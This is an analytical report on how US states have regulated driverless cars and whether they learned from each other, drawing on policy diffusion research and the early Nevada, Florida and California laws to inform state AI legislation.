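# What US States Learned from Regulating Driverless Cars, and What That Implies for State AI Laws

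## Driverless vehicles and the division of power between states and Washington

An autonomous vehicle (AV) has an automated driving system that can do all the driving, at least under set conditions, without a person supervising. In the United States, companies run AVs as taxis, delivery vehicles and freight trucks. Congress has never passed a general law on AVs, but since 2011 most states have written their own rules. These range from California's system of permits and reports to laws like Mississippi's, which require little more than ordinary insurance and a vehicle that can obey traffic law and stop safely when its driving system fails.

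Americans often defend this kind of variety by calling the states laboratories, where one state tries a rule, others watch what happens, and good rules spread. AV law offers about fifteen years of evidence on whether states learn from each other this way. That evidence is useful beyond driverless cars because states have begun to legislate on general-purpose AI, the models behind chatbots and software agents. In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) argued that state experiments would largely shape American AI policy, using AV law as their worked example.

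### Levels of automation and stages of use

Engineers and legislators describe automation with a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed together, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the system drives, but the person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions, and the occupants are only passengers. A Level 5 system would do all the driving without those limits, and nobody sells one yet. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith 2026), a paper for Connecticut's legislature, gives the ride service of Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, as the standard example of Level 4.

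A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, the particular streets, weather and types of road in which it is designed to operate. When the vehicle leaves this domain, it must hand over to a person, if there is one, or bring itself to a safe state such as a stop.

The important distinction is between driver assistance and automated driving. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2026) told a Senate committee on behalf of the AV industry's trade association that tens of millions of American cars and trucks have driver-assistance technology, and insisted that none of it is autonomous driving. State statutes do not all draw the line in the same place. In *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a study for the District of Columbia's transportation department, Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some states class SAE Levels 3 to 5 as fully automated and others only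 Levels 4 and 5. They also point out that the SAE scale is a vocabulary and not a safety standard. A car's level indicates who is supposed to be driving, and a Level 4 car can still drive badly.

A company usually reaches paying passengers in stages, and California's rules separate them most clearly. In the first stage, a trained safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches the system and takes over when needed. The next stage is testing without a safety driver. According to Buckley and colleagues, California's 2025 draft rules require the company at this stage to certify that the vehicle meets Level 4 or 5, notify local authorities, monitor any link to a remote operator and give police a plan for dealing with the vehicle. A company that is only testing may not charge the public for rides. Commercial deployment, meaning ordinary service to customers, requires another permit, and the company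 must certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside its approved domain.

Other states shorten or skip these steps. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's state-by-state table, *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), Arkansas requires a licensed driver in the vehicle for a program's first six months and Kansas for the first twelve, with exceptions. Arizona does not require one at Levels 4 and 5.

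### When the equipment is also the driver

For cars with human drivers, the division of power is long-established and fairly clear. The federal government, through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets safety standards for vehicle design and equipment. States license drivers, register vehicles, set insurance requirements and write traffic law. Cities manage curbs and local streets.

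An automated driving system is part of the vehicle but does the driver's work, which made it hard for state legislatures to define the "operator." Brookings' *The state of self-driving car laws across the U.S.*, written in 2018, contrasted a Tennessee law that named the driving system itself with a Georgia law that named whoever causes the system to engage, possibly from a remote fleet office. Licensing, traffic tickets and liability all depend on how a state defines the operator.

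The dispute between the states and the industry depends on what "performance" means. In the National Governors Association's *State, Territory, and Local Governments Urge Congress to Preserve Roadway Authority*, governors, legislators, mayors and highway officials accept that the "design, construction, and performance" of a vehicle is a federal matter. They claim authority over its operation, whether a human or a "vehicle decision-making system" is in charge. Farrah asked Congress for a federal framework covering AV design, construction and performance, which sounds like the same division. But when software drives, the vehicle's performance and its operation are the same behavior. A driverless car that rolls past a stop sign has a product defect and has also broken a traffic law. Either the state or the federal government can claim the case under its traditional authority, and the old division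 does not settle which of them should act.

In practice, states and Washington have both acted on the same conduct. In the first cities to host AVs, the vehicles got in the way of firefighters and police. California revised its emergency response requirements in April 2026. That summer, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, NHTSA wrote to AV companies telling them to improve how their vehicles deal with first responders.

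Neither the states nor Washington has set a comprehensive safety standard for automated driving, and NHTSA acknowledged in December 2024 that the data, methods and metrics for one did not yet exist. The agency's recent work has mostly concerned hardware. In June 2026 it dropped the requirement for foot-operated brakes in AVs, and in July it gave Zoox, which builds an unconventional robotaxi, a two-year exemption to operate 2,500 vehicles.

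State deployment laws do not usually require a company to show a regulator how well its software drives. FBT Gibbons, a law firm that compared the statutes in late 2024, found three conditions in most of them: the vehicle must be able to obey traffic law, must be able to reach a safe state if its system fails, and must carry a manufacturer's certification that it met federal standards.

### The state of the law and of the service in 2026

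Published counts of AV laws differ widely, mostly because they include different things. The narrowest count includes only statutes that allow deployment. By that measure, Kentucky became the 25th state in April 2024, according to RealClearPolicy's *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024), and MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* counted 26 states allowing full deployment in April 2026. The IIHS table of July 2026 also includes regulations and policies, and it counts 28 states that allow some form of deployment. Three of these allow only limited deployment: Louisiana for commercial vehicles, Michigan for on-demand networks, and Virginia for a pilot of the crash-cushion trucks that shield road crews. Eight more states and the District of Columbia allow only testing, and IIHS lists nothing for the other 14.

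Counts of states are higher under wider definitions. FBT Gibbons counted 35 by including laws on testing, convoys of electronically linked trucks, and task forces that only study the subject. Smith found 38 that address liability coverage for AVs in statutes, executive orders or agency guidance. The National Academies' *Multistate Coordination and Harmonization for AV Legislation* reported that over two-thirds of states had a law, an executive order or both.

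Whether Illinois is counted depends on the definition. The IIHS table lists nothing for it. Smith counts it as a testing state because of a 2018 executive order, and FBT Gibbons counts it because a statute stops its cities from banning AVs. The count of about 25 to 28 states is the useful one for judging whether states learned from one another, because nobody can learn how driverless service works out from a task force or a truck-convoy law.

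Preemption, where a higher government's law displaces the rules of a lower one, is harder to count. An early National League of Cities survey, reported by Smart Cities Dive, found five states that expressly barred cities from prohibiting AV pilots: Georgia, Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Texas. MultiState's *Autonomous Vehicles*, an undated overview, puts the number of states that preempt local AV rules at 14. A table in Buckley and colleagues' study, showing the law as of about June 2023, marks roughly 17. It omits Georgia and Nevada, both on the earlier list, so the compilers evidently disagree about what counts as preemption, and the figure of 17 is approximate even for that date. Cities may have more room to act where a state has no AV statute, but Great Plains Institute's *Aligning Autonomous Vehicles with Sustainability Goals* (2026) warns that their authority is then ambiguous.

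Driverless vehicles run in far fewer places than the laws allow. In August 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers in five metropolitan areas: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco (Stateline, *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules*). By February 2026 it had ten. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 in early September, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened to a first group of users. The company dropped the waiting lists in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Two weeks later it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The eleven markets named here are in seven states.

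Other companies run robotaxis in Las Vegas and driverless freight in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas. California did not allow autonomous trucks until April 2026, and by August three companies had permits under the new rules, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). One of them, Kodiak, was starting with a safety driver on board. Nationally, Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* cites a 2026 report of 360 million miles driven and 21 million robotaxi rides.

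States have meanwhile been slower to authorize driverless vehicles. In 2026 the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, helped defeat bills to allow them in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported that such bills had stalled in at least eight states by May, as unions raised concerns about jobs, road safety and local control.

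### Four readings of the record, and a test for learning

One can read this history as regulatory learning, in which a government changes or keeps a rule because of evidence about how a rule worked, at home or elsewhere. This is the strict form of the laboratory argument. In the theory Mallinson and colleagues describe, states try out policies, learn from each other and fix early failures before the federal government takes up an idea. They note that in practice policies can spread slowly and incompletely.

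The same facts could also show a race to the bottom, in which states competing for investment weaken their rules to attract or keep companies until all of them have weaker rules than any would have chosen alone. Mallinson and colleagues note that state legislators often point to competitors, especially neighbors, when they push a new policy. But it is hard to prove that competition has pushed a state below the rules it would have chosen alone, since a state with light rules may simply want them. The defeats of 2026 also count against a general race, since a good number of states have felt the pressure and not changed their rules.

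In forum shopping, a company places its activity where the rules suit it best, and no government has to change anything. The location of driverless trucks fits this pattern. Robotaxis fit it less well, because Waymo runs large services in California, which has some of the most demanding rules in the country. Companies also have other reasons to choose a city. The Great Plains Institute lists mild weather, regular street grids and strong demand for rides, and cites estimates that launching in a new city can take up to two years and cost $15 million to $30 million. Phoenix has both sunshine and a permissive state government, so a company's arrival there does not by itself show which one attracted it.

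States may also have tested very little. More than half of the states that allow deployment have none of the robotaxi or driverless freight services named above, so their laws have produced no driverless service to study. FBT Gibbons found that many of the statutes resemble one another, which leaves less variety to learn from than the number of laws suggests. Brookings noted in 2018 that many state laws had called for studies of automated driving, but that no state had yet published findings.

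These readings can overlap. A company that moves to a permissive state is forum shopping, but its driving there also produces evidence that another government may later use.

Showing that learning took place requires three things. Rules must have differed in a way that could affect results. Someone must have observed those results in a form that another government could use. Some government must then have changed its rule, or deliberately kept it, because of those results. Copying another state's statute without evidence of how it worked, which scholars call emulation, does not count as learning, even if the copied rule is good.

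The last condition is the hardest to show, though it is easy to assume. California long required companies to report disengagements, the times a test vehicle left automated mode. Brookings observed that the rate had held steady at about one per 200 miles for 14 months, and suggested that this may have prompted California to let companies test without a safety driver from April 2018. That is possible, but the suggestion rests on timing, and a regulator can relax a rule for many other reasons while the rate happens to be steady. Better evidence would be a stated reason in the rulemaking record, testimony that officials relied on, or a new provision aimed at a documented failure.

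The District of Columbia is now trying to meet the test. It still requires a driver in every AV. Charles Allen, the council member behind a bill to permit commercial service, has described being a "second mover" as a strategic advantage, though it could also be called free riding on cities that took the early risks. The District also paid for Buckley and colleagues' study, which drew on interviews with cities, states and operators. The study reviewed California, Ohio and Pennsylvania in detail, partly because their approach seemed closer to the District's own, and passed over Arizona and Texas as fairly hands-off. That selection is sensible for drafting a law, but it leaves out much of the variation that an experiment would need to compare. Allen's bill, which had its committee hearing in July 2026, would create permits, cap the number of vehicles and tax the miles they drive, with the revenue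 going to transit and to support for workers. Passing it would count as learning only to the extent that those provisions respond to results in other cities, rather than to worries about jobs and transit that the District would have had anyway.

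## What research on policy diffusion says about when governments learn

The image of states as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the US Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, and it granted no new licenses where supply was adequate. Ernest Liebmann had no license and challenged the law. The Court sided with him and barred Oklahoma from enforcing it, as Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts. Brandeis, who would have upheld the law, wrote that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory," trying out new policies "without risk to the rest of the country."

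Brandeis was asking judges to leave states alone. His sentence doesn't require other states to watch an experiment or use its result. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, list Supreme Court disputes over physician-assisted suicide, medical marijuana and jury trials in which the sentence was used to defend state discretion. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, use an economic model of states that can copy one another. They object that an experiment in one state may pose no risk to the rest of the country but may also do it no good.

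### Four ways a policy can spread

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choice affects the choices of others. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes it from convergence, in which the policies of different states grow more alike. Convergence can happen without any influence, since two legislatures facing the same problem may pass similar laws in the same year without knowing of each other's work. A map of which states have a law therefore cannot show that any of them learned from another.

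Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to measure four kinds of influence separately. In learning, officials consider whether a policy worked elsewhere. In imitation, also called emulation, they want to resemble the government that adopted the policy. In economic competition, they consider what they would gain from their neighbors or lose to them by adopting it. In coercion, a higher government pushes a lower one with grants or laws of its own, or uses preemption to stop it from acting.

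Shipan and Volden used smoking laws as their test case. Between 1975 and 2000, American cities passed many restrictions on smoking in government buildings and restaurants and on young people's access to cigarettes, and states legislated on the same subjects. Shipan and Volden followed all 675 cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000. For each type of restriction, they recorded the year a city adopted its first law and then removed that city from the count. They estimated how the odds of adoption in a given year changed with what other governments had already done, controlling for the city's size, income and education, and for state conditions such as smoking rates and tobacco lobbying.

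| Mechanism | What they measured | Change in odds of adoption, tested alone | Change with all four in one model, from their coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's people living under local restrictions, 10 points higher | +49% | about +38% |
| Competition | Population of cities within 10 miles that lack the restriction, relative to the city's own, one standard deviation higher | −33% | about −26% |
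| Imitation | Nearest bigger city in the state already has the restriction | about three times as high | about +58% |
| Coercion | State has its own law | −26% | about −29% |
| Coercion | State law preempts local ones | −94% | about −94% |

The imitation effect shrinks most in the combined model. A city whose bigger neighbor had a restriction was often in a state where many other cities had one too, and much of what looked like copying the neighbor was a response to all of them. When Shipan and Volden used what other governments had done two years earlier, the imitation effect also fell by nearly half and became hard to distinguish from zero, while the learning and competition effects fell by less than a quarter. This fits the theory that a city that wants to look like its neighbor acts soon or loses interest, while evidence about a policy takes years to arrive and stays useful afterward.

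Larger cities also responded more to restrictions elsewhere in their state and less to a bigger neighbor's example. Each further 1% of the state's population living under a restriction raised the odds of adoption by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. The boost from a bigger neighbor's example was 59% in the smaller city and 34% in the larger one, and it vanished at about 1.2 million people. Shipan and Volden attribute this pattern to large cities having bigger and more professional governments, which are better able to study what others have done. They had earlier found that more professional state governments likewise learned more readily from their own cities.

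They found that competition made cities reluctant to move first, but saw no sign that cities stayed permissive to draw customers away from neighbors with restrictions. Coercion worked on both large and small cities, though it could set off a rush to pass local rules beforehand. When North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass smoking rules that would survive a preemption law, they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

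The study's main weakness is that Shipan and Volden did not measure whether any city's restriction worked. They measured the opportunity to learn, reasoning that officials cannot learn from a policy nobody has tried and can learn more when it covers more people. They defend this shortcut for smoking because research found that the restrictions could reduce smoking without hurting restaurants' business, and because cities rarely repealed them. They concede that if there were little evidence of success, it would be hard to say what cities were learning.

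AV laws do not meet that condition. A smoking ban changes what happens in restaurants as soon as the city enforces it, but a law permitting driverless cars changes nothing on the road until a company deploys them there. Most states that permit driverless cars don't have any yet, so a count of AV statutes would greatly overstate the opportunity to learn.

### Pairs of states and the copying of success

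*States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) provides a stronger test because it measures results. It examines the Children's Health Insurance Program from 1998 to 2001. The program gives states federal money to cover children and lets them design much of the coverage. States were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. Success mattered more when a change lowered a program's costs than when it raised them, and more when a legislature rather than an administrative agency made the change. States also copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not simply their neighbors.

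The finding about agencies is surprising because one might expect specialists to follow the evidence more closely than legislators do. It is also a reason for caution about driverless car regulation, since California leaves much of the detail to its Department of Motor Vehicles.

Volden studied pairs of states, or dyads, a method that Gilardi and Füglister (2008) explain in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*. Most diffusion studies have one row of data for each state in each year. A dyadic study has one row for each ordered pair of states in each year, so each state is the possible receiver of a policy in some rows and the possible sender in others. The researcher enters a 1 if the receiver adopts a policy this year that the sender already had last year, and a 0 otherwise. A statistical model then estimates which features of the sender, the receiver or the pair make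 a 1 more likely. These features can include whether the sender's policy succeeded.

A state in easy circumstances may get good results from a poor program, so results alone are an unreliable measure of success. Gilardi and Füglister adapted Volden's approach to health-insurance subsidies in the Swiss cantons. They predicted each canton's generosity from its insurance premiums, the share of residents receiving a subsidy and its use of federal funds. In 2000 Vaud paid more than predicted, so it counted as successful, while Geneva paid less. They admit that not every canton aimed to be generous. Scoring AV laws would raise the same problem, since some states mainly want safety and others mainly want investment.

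A 1 in the data means that one government's policy became more like another's, but whether the other government influenced the change is a guess. In Gilardi and Füglister's invented example, Zurich switches to a policy that Geneva and Bern already have. The Zurich-Geneva and Zurich-Bern rows both get a 1, although Zurich's officials may have studied only one of the two cantons, or neither.

*Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke 2009) showed that this way of coding creates a bias. Suppose every state is moving from no law to the same law, each for its own reasons. At first, the early adopters are the only states that others can come to resemble, so later adopters all seem to follow them. Anything the early adopters have in common, even warm weather, then looks like a reason for others to copy them. Boehmke proposed dropping the rows in which the receiver already has the sender's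 policy and so cannot move toward it. In simulations, this gave much more accurate results.

Volden's study is less exposed to the problem, as Gilardi and Füglister point out. Children's insurance programs differed in several ways, including eligibility, benefits, waiting periods and copayments, and states were not all moving in one direction. State AV laws look more like Boehmke's bad case, because most of the movement since 2011 has been from no statute to a statute. Studies of their spread, such as Robles and Mallinson's, need to account for this. Even with the correction, states may be learning privately, each from its own experience. Callander and Harstad credit a model by Volden, Ting and Carpenter with showing how hard it often is to distinguish such learning from diffusion.

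### Why a state may prefer to wait

A government can copy a successful policy only after another government has risked trying it. Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) began the formal study of why too few governments might take that risk. A politician who wants to stay in office risks blame if an experiment fails. If it succeeds, politicians elsewhere can adopt the policy without taking that risk, and their voters benefit too. Each politician therefore has a reason to let someone else go first, which is known as the free-riding problem.

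This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the logic of Callander and Harstad's model. Two identical states, A and B, can each run a pilot program that costs $30 million and has a 50% chance of success, independent of the other's. A successful policy is worth $100 million to any state that has it. A state whose pilot fails, or that doesn't run one, can copy its neighbor's successful policy for free.

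If A were alone, it would run the pilot, because the expected benefit of $50 million exceeds the $30 million cost. But if B is running a pilot, A can wait and expect $50 million without paying anything. If A runs one too, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 75%, which is worth $75 million. After paying $30 million, A would be left with $45 million, which is $5 million less than it would expect from waiting.

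| Expected net benefit, $ millions | B runs a pilot | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs a pilot** | A 45, B 45 | A 20, B 50 |
| **A waits** | A 50, B 20 | A 0, B 0 |

Two pilots would be best for the states together, with a total of $90 million. But once one state has committed to a pilot, the other prefers to wait, so they end up with one pilot and a total of $70 million. Each state would also rather be the one that waits, which can delay even that pilot. In general, let a success be worth 1, let *p* be the chance of success and let *k* be the cost. A lone state experiments if *p* > *k*. A state whose identical neighbor is already experimenting does so only if *p*(1 − *p*) > *k*, because its own pilot helps only when it succeeds and the neighbor's fails.

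States free ride less when they differ. Suppose a policy built for one state fits the other badly and is worth $20 million less there. Waiting now gives A a 50% chance of $80 million, which is worth $40 million. Running a pilot alongside B is also worth $40 million to A, and if the fit were any worse, A would prefer to run its own. If both states run pilots, they get $80 million between them, which is more than identical states get from their single pilot. Callander and Harstad prove more generally that if experiments are cheap enough, states left to themselves do best when they are somewhat different from one another.

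In their model, states also choose what kind of experiment to run, and a state can get its neighbor to run its own by designing a pilot that the neighbor cannot easily use. Moderately similar states therefore choose designs that are further apart than the ones they would each prefer. Both would gain from an agreement to stop, but neither can rely on the other to keep it. The pair would do best if each state adjusted its experiment slightly toward the other's needs, so that both could use the results.

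A state designing a pilot for itself probably has little reason to spend money on making the results useful elsewhere, for example by collecting data in the same form as other states. It is harder to believe that many legislators spoil their own programs to stop neighboring states from copying them, and a model is not evidence that they do.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that lets states experiment and later imposes one policy on all of them. States then compete to have their own policy chosen, which can make their experiments more similar. Callander describes a "clumsy central government" that cannot dictate much but can nudge states in the same direction (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2015). However, a single policy will fit some states badly. If the designs of the experiments are held fixed, the remedy also increases states' incentive to experiment only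 when pilots are more likely to fail than to succeed. It also depends on states expecting the central government to act, and Congress has not done so on AVs in fifteen years.

The strength of the free-riding problem also depends on which benefits the first mover keeps. *Laboratories of Democracy?* (Galle and Leahy 2009) examines the free-riding argument and the conditions under which governments might innovate anyway. Driverless cars plausibly offer a first-mover advantage, since a state that attracts test fleets and engineering jobs by acting early may keep them after other states copy its law. That would explain why states were willing to pass laws first, but it would not give them a reason to study how those laws work.

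### Networks, ideology and ready-made bills

In *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, Tyler and Gerken (2021) start from the same obstacles and ask how states manage to innovate at all. They argue that national networks of interest groups, activists and funders do most of the work of developing and promoting new policies. These networks supply research, model bills and talking points, and give elected officials political reasons to support a policy. They also draw on federal power to change the conditions in which states act. A network has less reason to free ride than a state does, because it gains wherever its policy passes and can spread the cost of drafting across many legislatures.

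This could help or hurt learning. A network active in thirty states is well placed to notice what went wrong in one of them and fix the bill before it reaches the next. But it could just as easily get the same bill passed in all thirty before anyone knows whether it works, and the country would then learn little more from thirty laws than from one.

Legislatures do copy bill text wholesale. Jansa, Hansen and Gray, in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, compared the wording of state laws and found that less professional legislatures, which have fewer resources, borrowed more of their text from other states. Shipan and Volden found much the same pattern among small cities. Copying can still involve learning, because a legislature may borrow a law that it knows has worked. The resemblance among AV statutes therefore does not by itself show emulation.

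Officials also choose which evidence to look at. In survey experiments for *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), Butler, Volden and colleagues described other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies to American municipal officials and offered to tell them more. Officials ideologically predisposed against a policy were less interested in learning about it. Their reluctance weakened when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere.

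In *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, Gilardi (2010) found a related split among governments of wealthy democracies deciding whether to cut unemployment benefits. Right-wing governments responded more to how earlier cuts had affected other governments' election results, while left-wing governments responded more to the cuts' policy effects. Both groups were learning, but a government that relies on evidence that a rule wins votes is not doing regulatory learning, because that evidence does not show how the rule worked.

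### Races to the bottom

Competition between states counts as a race to the bottom only if states loosen their rules when their rivals are laxer and don't tighten them as much when their rivals are stricter. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for that pattern in states' enforcement of federal rules on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States did respond to the enforcement efforts of the states they competed with for investment, but not in this lopsided way.

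Konisky's evidence concerns the enforcement of federal standards, which set a floor under what states can do. AV law has no comprehensive federal safety standard for driving software, so states have more room to weaken their rules. Still, the finding shows that states do compete without necessarily ending up with weak rules, so anyone claiming a race has to show which way the rules moved as well as that states were competing.

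Mallinson and colleagues describe entrepreneurs who develop a product where the rules are favorable and then press other governments to change their rules to match. Forum shopping would then start a regulatory race, which the researchers allow could be to the top or the bottom.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Learning, imitation and competition can each make a state more likely to adopt a policy its neighbors have, so adoption dates alone rarely show which one was responsible. The research suggests some better ways to tell them apart.

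| Mechanism | Points toward it | Points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory learning | Officials cite results from a place that used the rule, and the new rule answers a problem that arose there | The government acted before any results existed |
| Emulation | Nearly identical text, soon after a prominent state acted | The borrower rewrote the parts that had caused trouble |
| Race to the bottom | States loosen rules in turn after rivals do, and officials cite lost business | States tighten when rivals tighten |
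| Forum shopping | Companies move and no government changes its rules | Companies expand in states with strict rules |
| Free riding | A government that wants the policy holds off while others bear the early risk | The government had no interest in the policy |
| Coercion | A change follows a higher government's law, grant or threat | The lower government had already made the change |

A government can free ride and learn at the same time. It can wait, study the results elsewhere and then write a better rule, as the District of Columbia hopes to do. Free riding does harm when governments all wait for one another and the experiments they could have learned from are never run.

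In some fields, distance helps researchers distinguish learning from competition. Shipan and Volden describe how Berry and Baybeck, studying lotteries and welfare benefits, used detailed maps to find where people lived close enough to a state border to cross it. Competition should be strongest there, while officials can learn from a state across the country. Distance is less useful for studying driverless cars because competition need not be local: a company looking for a test site can compare Arizona with Florida as easily as with Nevada.

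A state's own experience also affects how much it learns from other states. Boehmke and Witmer, as Shipan and Volden describe their work, studied states' casino agreements with Native American tribes. Learning and competition both helped explain a state's first agreements, but only competition explained later ones, because by then the state had its own experience and less need to learn from others. A state with years of AV testing may similarly revise its rules mostly on its own evidence. This is still regulatory learning, but a study that looked only for influence between states would miss it.

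Officials' statements are useful evidence of learning, but they can mislead. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of how people described smoking restrictions, found that the spread of restrictions among the states that influence a given state predicted some of the terms of debate there. Policies elsewhere can therefore change what people argue in a hearing without changing any rule. Legislators may also cite another state's results to support a bill they already wanted. The citation is stronger evidence of learning when the results arrived before the legislators took a position, or led them to do something their allies disliked.

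Failures are the best test of whether a state is learning from California or only imitating it, because an imitator will keep copying California after a rule goes wrong, while a state that is learning will drop the rule, change it or decline to adopt it. Serious crashes and permit suspensions also have dates and are usually investigated, so researchers can check which governments knew what had happened and which of them then changed a rule.

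## The first state laws and the study of how they spread

When Nevada passed the first AV law in 2011, no state had experience with one, and the states that followed over the next year had barely any. The main study of how these laws spread nevertheless concludes that states adopted them mostly through learning. Whether that is right depends on what legislators and officials knew at the time and on what counts as learning.

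### Nevada acts at Google's request

Google had developed a self-driving car and wanted a state to authorize it. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun*, the company came to Nevada after running into regulatory problems elsewhere, and the state passed a law at its request. Google probably did not need one. *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* (Calo, 2011) argued that a car may drive itself wherever no law forbids it, so the main effect of Nevada's Assembly Bill 511 would be to remove doubt.

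The Assembly's transportation committee heard the bill on April 7, 2011. David Goldwater, who also represented two taxi companies that afternoon, presented the driverless-car provisions for Google. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) show that his case was mainly economic. He said the cars would be safer and use less fuel, but he answered "Why Nevada?" by saying that a state whose law was ahead of the technology could attract manufacturing and engineering. Google wanted no grants or tax breaks.

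One member, Randy Kirner, asked whether anyone had committed to developing the technology in Nevada, or whether it would also appear in California, Arizona, Utah and Michigan. Goldwater replied that it was hard to commit to any one place, but that companies go where the laws are forward-looking. Other members asked who would set the insurance requirements, whether the state would have to run the tests itself, and how many years away the cars were. Nobody testified against the bill. Nobody asked how often the test cars had crashed or needed a person to take over, and Goldwater gave no figures.

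The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made the most practical contribution. The bill called for a new class of driver's license, but the DMV asked for an endorsement on the ordinary license instead. Together with a later starting date, this would let it run the program without extra money.

Nevada's driverless car bill passed the Assembly 36 to 6 and the Senate 20 to 1 (Calo, 2011, *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*). The enacted text, *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (Nevada Legislature), defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and GPS coordinates to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator." It required the DMV to write regulations authorizing these vehicles, create a driver's license endorsement for operating them, set safety and performance standards, and designate areas for testing. The legislature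 had decided to allow self-driving cars but left most decisions about their safety to the DMV.

Google also got Nevada to pass a second bill, which exempted the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car from the state's ban on texting, according to HotHardware's *Nevada Approves Driverless Car Law*. In July 2011, the month after the governor signed AB 511, the company gave him and other officials rides in one of its cars. The DMV then wrote its regulations with Google, carmakers, insurers, universities and police. By the time it finished, in February 2012, several other states had similar bills (Lake Tahoe News' *Nevada creates rules for self driving vehicles* (2012)).

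### Florida and California, and what Nevada took back from them

Florida's law, enacted in April 2012, let anyone with a driver's license operate an AV without a special endorsement. A company testing an AV on public roads had to keep a person in the car who could take over, and had to show $5 million in insurance or an equivalent bond.

California followed in September, when Governor Jerry Brown signed its bill at Google's headquarters. The law set the same $5 million requirement for testing and also required a driver who could take over, but it gave the state much more control. Manufacturers needed a special permit to test on public roads, as Mallinson and colleagues note, and the California DMV had until the start of 2015 to write rules for both testing and public use. The permits and public reports for which California became known came from this rulemaking.

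Florida cannot have been responding to how Nevada's law worked in practice, because Nevada did not issue Google its first test license until May 2012. California could draw on only a few months of Nevada's experience with a handful of cars. But both states could read Nevada's law, and Florida improved on its definition of an autonomous vehicle, which could arguably have covered a car with advanced driver assistance. Florida excluded features such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control unless they could drive the car without a person controlling or monitoring it, and California included a similar exclusion.

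In 2013 Nevada replaced its definition with one close to Florida's and put the $5 million insurance requirement into its statute. Within two years, the first state to legislate was borrowing from the second. The new definition was better drafted, but it is harder to argue that the insurance figure was based on evidence, because so few driverless cars had been on the road that there were hardly any claims from which to calculate it.

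### The first states loosen their rules

All three states soon rewrote their laws. In 2016 Florida dropped its special conditions for testing, including the requirement that a person be in the car. According to Stinnesbeck's *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), written for Nevada's legislature, California passed three bills in 2017 that repealed restrictions on applications and expanded opportunities for testing. By then 21 states and the District of Columbia had some kind of AV law, though a few had only commissioned studies.

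Nevada also rewrote its law in 2017. Assembly Bill 69 allowed driverless vehicles to carry paying passengers and had companies certify for themselves that a vehicle could obey traffic law and bring itself to a safe stop. It barred local governments from imposing any tax, fee or other requirement on AVs. But it also began requiring anyone testing an AV to report certain crashes to the DMV.

Cory Hunt, an official from the governor's economic development office, presented the bill to a Senate committee on a Friday evening in June. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2017), he said the state was scaling back the DMV's authority, "including some safety standards that were previously established," because the technology had advanced. He did not describe any problem those standards had caused, or any city rule that had hindered a company. Waymo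 and General Motors spoke in support. The committee approved the bill unanimously 25 minutes after the hearing began.

Hunt said that the bill's language resembled what Colorado, Michigan, Florida and Georgia had considered, and that its definitions came from SAE. When a senator asked whether the penalties also came from another state, Hunt answered that the $750 threshold for property damage reflected the minimal damage other states had reported. Although this looks like regulatory learning, Nevada already required ordinary drivers to report crashes that caused $750 in damage. The drafters may simply have used that figure and cited the evidence from other states afterward to explain it.

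The rewrites of 2016 and 2017 partly resemble a race to the bottom, but the evidence does not show that competition led Nevada to adopt looser rules than it would otherwise have chosen. Three states loosened their rules within two years, and Nevada was competing for the industry. Stinnesbeck lists further encouraging the industry as one of AB 69's aims, alongside safety, and the Las Vegas Sun reported that Nevada wanted to protect its lead in testing. However, Hunt cited no company that had left for a laxer state, and a legislature that had written rules for experimental cars with drivers would have needed new ones for cars without drivers in any case.

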